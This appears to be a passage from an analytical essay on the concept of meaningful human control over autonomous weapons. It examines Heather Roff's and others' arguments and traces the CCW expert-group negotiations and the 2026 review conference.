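The briefing paper also mentions an unpublished comparison by Roff between advanced autonomous weapons and the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, although nobody holds the animal responsible. The comparison helps with weapons that learn their behaviour through training. But an animal that finds a mine does not decide to kill anyone, and dereliction of duty seems a minor charge when an autonomous weapon strikes a clinic.

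### Vagueness and the case for relying on existing law

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude". Governments might appear to have solved the problem while meaning different things by it. UNIDIR had already suggested that a precise definition might be unnecessary, because the law of war contains other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair argument for a general principle, but when states wanted to stop blinding lasers, they wrote a specific protocol rather than rely on "unnecessary suffering". Meaningful human control would probably need specific rules too.

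The four elements make the phrase less vague, but they all depend on what counts as "sufficient". Roff and Moyes concede that specifying this "may be difficult in detailed terms". Horowitz and Scharre propose that operators have sufficient information when they can ensure that their action is lawful, but their definition doesn't specify how certain an operator must be. It also requires informed, conscious decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but not the ability to intervene after launch.

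No single numerical limit could suit both a city and an ocean, but states can set limits for particular weapons. UNIDIR mentions a precedent, the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

Another objection is that existing law is enough. Britain took this position in 2013, and some governments add that they review every new weapon for legality. Moyes replies that reviewers test a weapon against terms such as "attack", whose meaning autonomous weapons may stretch. A reviewer who accepts that an attack can last all day will approve a weapon designed for day-long attacks. Reviews are still useful, but reviewers need agreed limits. Horowitz and Scharre ask what an additional requirement would achieve if a weapon could already comply with existing rules. The best answer available to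 Roff and Moyes is that it would settle the meaning of those rules before governments loosen them.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control

In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, proposed more definite content. They wanted human control to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, to keep someone legally responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they distinguished five levels:

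1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses one.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on if-then rules for exceptions, based on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, might operate at level 4 because it only defends against incoming fire. Loitering, learning and swarming would be reasons for stricter control.

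Both radar missions are at level 5, so the default forbids both, even the short one that would probably satisfy Roff and Moyes. This is a clearer answer than the elements provide, and it puts the burden on governments that want less control, but states would have to negotiate an exception for each acceptable use.

The levels also show who chooses the target, but not how well that person understands the choice. Someone who approves every target on a screen without thinking is at level 3 but has no more meaningful control than the person with the light bulb. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore added duties to train operators and to build systems that can explain their choices, though they admitted that deep neural networks made such explanations difficult.

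### The elements in the negotiations of 2025–2026

People still cite these elements but no longer agree on what to call them. Late in 2024, Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* still listed them as essential, although Roff had come to doubt the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated the wording in the diplomats' draft, "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", as equivalent to meaningful human control.

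By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Much of it resembles the 2016 elements in the form of practical measures. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. They should also provide understandable interfaces and training, and ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself. Another measure would prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning, without human intervention. Roff and Moyes hardly discussed this problem.

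The draft does not require a person to judge each attack. Its limit on the number of engagements is easier to apply because engagements are easier to count than attacks, but one person could approve twenty engagements at once. It also contains no figures. The long radar mission might still violate a separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

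The chair had moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move suggested a new obligation, but Turkey rejected this reading in September 2026. Its delegate said that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

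The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the wording changed again to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that the governments had settled little. Austria regretted that important paragraphs had disappeared after a few delegations demanded late changes. Russia supported human control but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. If Russia's view prevails, Horowitz and Scharre will have been right to warn about a platitude.

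Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient foundation for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). On 18 November the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", still using Article 36's phrase. The CCW's review conference ended that week without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

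## Human judgment and the delegation of authority to use force

The four elements cover what people must know and do when they use an autonomous weapon, but not why a machine shouldn't choose the target if it could choose well. Roff addressed that question in her October 2016 University of Oxford lecture, arguing that people must not hand the choice over.

### The argument from delegation

Roff compared two Greek ideas. "Autonomous" first described people who give themselves laws, such as the free men who governed a Greek city, and she could not picture a weapon joining them. She preferred *autexousia*, which she explained as the power and authorization to act, along with the moral faculties that make someone fit to receive that authorization. Her argument has six steps:

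1. The authority to use force in war begins with a legitimate authority, which in the United States is Congress. It passes through the president and the chain of command to the private on the ground.
2. This authority includes a moral right. Soldiers may do things in war that would be murder in peacetime, and in return they take on obligations.
3. Anyone who delegates the authority therefore hands over a moral right.
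4. Only someone with the necessary moral faculties can receive such a right.
5. Existing machines lack those faculties.
6. Selecting a target is an exercise of the right, so people may not delegate it to a machine.

In the published transcript, Roff calls it "morally permissible" to give machines this choice. She must have said "impermissible", because in her next sentence she says that machines lack the moral and technical capabilities to follow the rules of war.

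Roff illustrated delegation with the purchase of a house that she and her husband bought while she was in Oxford. She signed a power of attorney that let him sign the papers for her and do nothing else in her name. The example works well for scope, since a military order also permits some acts and not others. It is less helpful for deciding who can be a delegate. If she had set up a standing order to pay the mortgage, the bank's computer, which has no moral faculties, would have moved her money every month. Nobody would object, because she would be making the payments herself through the computer.

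The argument therefore depends on whether a commander who activates a weapon is delegating authority or using a tool. If the weapon is a tool, the commander keeps the authority and step 3 never applies. Soldiers who bury a landmine, for example, don't delegate anything to it, even though they don't choose when it explodes. Roff and Moyes had treated autonomous weapons as tools in their briefing paper six months before the lecture. In the lecture, Roff described them as both object and agent, because they can plan and make decisions without being moral agents. She said she had "no idea yet" where they belonged between the authorities who declare war and the soldiers who fight it.

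A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. Suppose a weapon strikes a radar that its commander had never considered. Either the machine chose the target without authority, or nobody chose it, and both are unacceptable if authorized people must decide on attacks. But this version forbids much less. A commander who knows about the only radar in a valley and sends a weapon to find and destroy it has made the decision, so the argument again depends on how much the commander knew.

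Roff also argued that machines could not do the job properly. Even if they might distinguish fighters from civilians better than people do, she argued, precaution and proportionality would still depend on context. For example, a civilian train may become a lawful target when it carries military supplies. She thought that hand-written rules were too brittle for this and that an army would need a system that learns, but she doubted that such a system could weigh proportionality either. This was a prediction about technology, and it is now less secure than the moral argument because AI has improved so much since 2016.

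Roff thought that if machines acquired the necessary capacities, they might be moral agents with rights of their own, and armies would have to ask whether using them was conscription. But a machine might also estimate civilian harm more accurately than any officer without being a moral agent. Roff could object to such a machine only by arguing that activating it delegates a moral right, which is the most doubtful part of her argument.

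### Detecting, selecting and self-defence

Roff made an exception for purely defensive weapons, which scan constantly but act only when they sense an incoming shell or missile. In her view, these weapons don't select a target, because somebody else made the selection "at some other point in time." The exception was very narrow and did not cover preventive strikes or weapons that react to people who behave oddly in a crowd.

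The distinction between detecting and selecting would excuse too many weapons. If the defensive gun is excused because people made the selection earlier, then a munition that matches radars against a stored library should be excused too, even when the radar is next to a clinic.

A better reason for the exception is that one judgment beforehand can usually cover many defensive shots. A shell on its way to a base is a military object no matter who is nearby, and destroying it protects people. This reason would not apply to every defensive weapon. Firing at distant aircraft near a busy air route requires a new judgment each time, even when a ship does it in self-defense.

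Roff had earlier taken a much stricter view of defensive war. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015), she argued that even a state facing clear aggression is not justified in going to war if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons, because the weapons would make peace harder to negotiate and set off an arms race. In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (2022), Blanchard and Taddeo replied that objections of this kind overlook how difficult it is to calculate proportionality for an entire war.

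### "Control" or "judgment"

Roff wrote *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?* for the CCW's review conference in December 2016, with support from Canada's Department of National Defence. She wanted to know whether the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", could be reconciled with the American one, "appropriate human judgment".

The United States explained why it preferred the term "judgment" to "control" in a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction for the Group of Governmental Experts. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, for example by approving each recommended strike out of reflex. It added that automation could help people carry out what they had judged to be right. Roff and Moyes had made the same point about operators with their example of an uninformed person pressing a button,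 so here the two sides disagreed mostly about vocabulary.

Roff described her 2016 argument in a later essay, *Magnifying human confusion*, for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She started from the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which places the duties of distinction and proportionality on "persons", not on "the weapons themselves", because an object cannot have legal obligations. She was right that meaningful human control rests on the same idea, but placing the duty on people, as Article 57 also does, doesn't settle how much of the work a weapon may do.

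She then connected these duties with two terms from US military doctrine. Positive control is the assurance that forces will carry out authoritative instructions, and negative control is the prevention of unauthorized use. For a munition that seeks out radars, positive control means that it attacks the radars its commander ordered it to attack, and negative control means that it attacks nothing else. These terms are more useful than "meaningful" or "appropriate" because testers can look for each kind of failure separately. However, they leave open how specific the order must be. A munition ordered to destroy any radar in a province could pass both tests without its commander knowing what it would hit.

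Article 36 put more emphasis on limits when it announced the paper. It argued that if the law requires people to make the decisions that uphold distinction, proportionality and precaution, armed forces must restrict their use of autonomous weapons so that commanders can still make those decisions. It said systems capable of learning would be unacceptable because commanders would have serious difficulty knowing their likely effects.

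That conclusion is too broad if it covers every weapon that has ever learned. Engineers can train a neural network to recognize tanks, freeze it, and then test it. The frozen network may still make strange mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but it won't change after the commander has approved it. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may change, which would make the test results and the commander's experience out of date. The argument is against any weapon whose effects the commander cannot know, and learning is only one possible reason for not knowing them.

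Roff had said in the lecture that weapons with fixed rules were too brittle for complicated surroundings and that only learning systems might cope. If learning systems are unacceptable too, as the paper argues, there is very little room for autonomous weapons in such places apart from the narrow defensive exception.

### Roff's reassessment of 2024

The later essay, which Roff wrote in 2024, is very different in tone. It came a week after a conference in Vienna where representatives of more than 140 countries discussed regulating autonomous weapons, mostly in terms of "human control". By then she was an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses and had served as an expert on the project that produced the US Defense Department's five AI ethics principles. She thought academics, politicians and campaigners had misunderstood the concept she had helped to develop.

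In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay, Roff wrote that meaningful human control means processes and rules that people create and govern. It had never meant physical control over a weapon, which people have always lost once they release it, "from slings to long bows to nuclear weapons". She therefore objected to all talk of people being in, on, or overseeing "the loop". Someone who insists that a human pull the trigger may end up preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate system that would harm fewer people.

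Her criticism of the loop is persuasive. A person can be in the loop and approve every target without thinking, or be out of it after very carefully planning an attack on an isolated radar. But as Roff pointed out, the mortar example doesn't show that an autonomous weapon is better. Autonomy is a behaviour, separate from precision. An unguided bomb could behave autonomously, and a very precise missile could have no autonomy.

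She also described an autonomous weapon that might be acceptable, a combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses enemy threats with its own computers, chooses a munition, attacks a threat and flies home. Roff wrote that it could be "completely permissible" under meaningful human control and under appropriate human judgment, though it might also fail. The autonomous weapon would be the whole aircraft, including its sensors and communications, not just the missile it fired.

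Parts of this fit the 2016 work. Roff and Moyes had never required a person to fire every weapon, and many of their requirements concerned design, training and accountability. Roff could fairly complain that people who equated their concept with a human operator had not read the paper.

The essay fits the rules about attacks less well. The briefing paper required that timely intervention be possible, but the essay does not require this for the aircraft. If the aircraft destroys one air-defence battery and then finds another, the attack-by-attack rule of 2016 would also require a person to judge the second attack. In 2024, Roff attributed the focus on single attacks mainly to Moyes, and wrote that for legal reviews the level of analysis "does not necessarily matter" if a weapon can be used lawfully.

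The aircraft is even harder to reconcile with the Oxford lecture. It finds and attacks threats by itself far from home, which Roff said people may not delegate, and the exception for weapons that respond to incoming fire does not cover it. In a 2024 blog post, she still called permissible delegation "the rub" but declined to set out its limits there. She also did not repeat the rule against learning systems, writing only that the science of assuring autonomous systems was "still nascent" and that technical standards would remain under negotiation.

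The greatest weakness of the new account is that it sets no standard for the "processes and rules" it requires. Every modern armed force has rules for its weapons. Roff wrote that a weapon that fails to comply with the rules is impermissible, but a government with lax rules could easily comply with them. She observed that no state had publicly rejected responsible processes for developing and using these weapons. This may reflect real agreement, or the requirement may be too weak for anyone to oppose.

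Roff also claimed that the two wordings are "essentially saying the same thing". That is true of how she used them, but not of how governments now use them. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), describes a distinction that Pakistan proposed in Geneva in September 2025. Human judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to act on that judgment by starting, stopping or changing the attack. A commander who judges a strike correctly at launch has exercised judgment, but has lost control if a school bus then stops beside the target and there is no way to call the weapon back.

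The reassessment brings Roff closer to Israel's 2015 position that people can embed their judgment in a weapon beforehand through design, testing and rules of use. Her view still differs because the processes she describes continue during and after the fighting. An engineer can program a weapon with a list of lawful targets or a maximum search time, but cannot know in advance who will be standing near a radar when the weapon strikes it. Embedded judgment is therefore most plausible where the surroundings are stable.

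Supporters of a treaty want firmer limits. Human Rights Watch proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and also those that target people. All others could operate only under meaningful human control. The ban on targeting people would apply however good an army's procedures were, and regardless of how "control" is defined. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed draft wording under which responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons they meaningfully control. This is close to the defensible part of Roff's lecture, that a commander who activates a weapon remains responsible and needs enough knowledge of the attack and power over it for that responsibility to be fair.

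### The CCW from 2016 to 2026

States accepted a general version of this principle fairly early. In 2019, the CCW's members agreed that human responsibility for decisions to use force "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). They did not agree on a treaty. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The same year, the CCW gave its Group of Governmental Experts the more cautious task of formulating by consensus the "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

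After 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, the group agreed in its final report on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description covers weapons and other components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

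The description still uses the word "select", which is as ambiguous as when Roff complained about it, but it fits two of her other points. It can cover a network in which one machine finds the target and another attacks it, which is where she expected autonomy to appear first. It also treats the whole system as the weapon, as she did with the aircraft. EJIL: Talk! warns that the description may be too broad, since a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute data. On the other hand, the reference to loss of life might exclude guns that only shoot down shells, which would create something like Roff's defensive exception.

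The report's phrase "control and human judgment" reversed the word order of earlier drafts. 한겨레21 describes the order as one of the most disputed points of the session. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the earlier order, because in the new one "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", which a machine might then exercise by itself. The word "meaningful" had been removed long before. On 1 September, UNODA listed a side event whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

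The group also removed much of what would have made either word more definite. By 한겨레21's comparison with the draft of June 2026, the final report no longer contains:

- the prohibition on using a weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires;
- the rule that a weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission without human action or approval;
- the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself;
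- the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The first two deletions concern the problem that led Roff to reject learning systems in December 2016. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess harm using the information available before an attack, and does not require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States called the prohibition redundant because another provision already required states to use the weapons lawfully. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable weapons.

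Israel is right that commanders may act on reasonable estimates, but a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects has no basis for one. The American point is stronger, because an attack with wholly unforeseeable effects would probably be unlawful anyway. Still, the deleted sentence gave commanders something specific to check before launch, which a general duty to obey the law does not. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the report still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That may preserve part of Roff's condition, depending on how governments interpret it.

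The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse these elements and decide on further work. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, most states at the November 2026 conference at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft under consideration still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three it no longer contained the word "negotiate" or the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions.

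The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that they did not settle its content or whether it would be legally binding. Because the CCW works by consensus, any single member can prevent the instrument from becoming a binding protocol.
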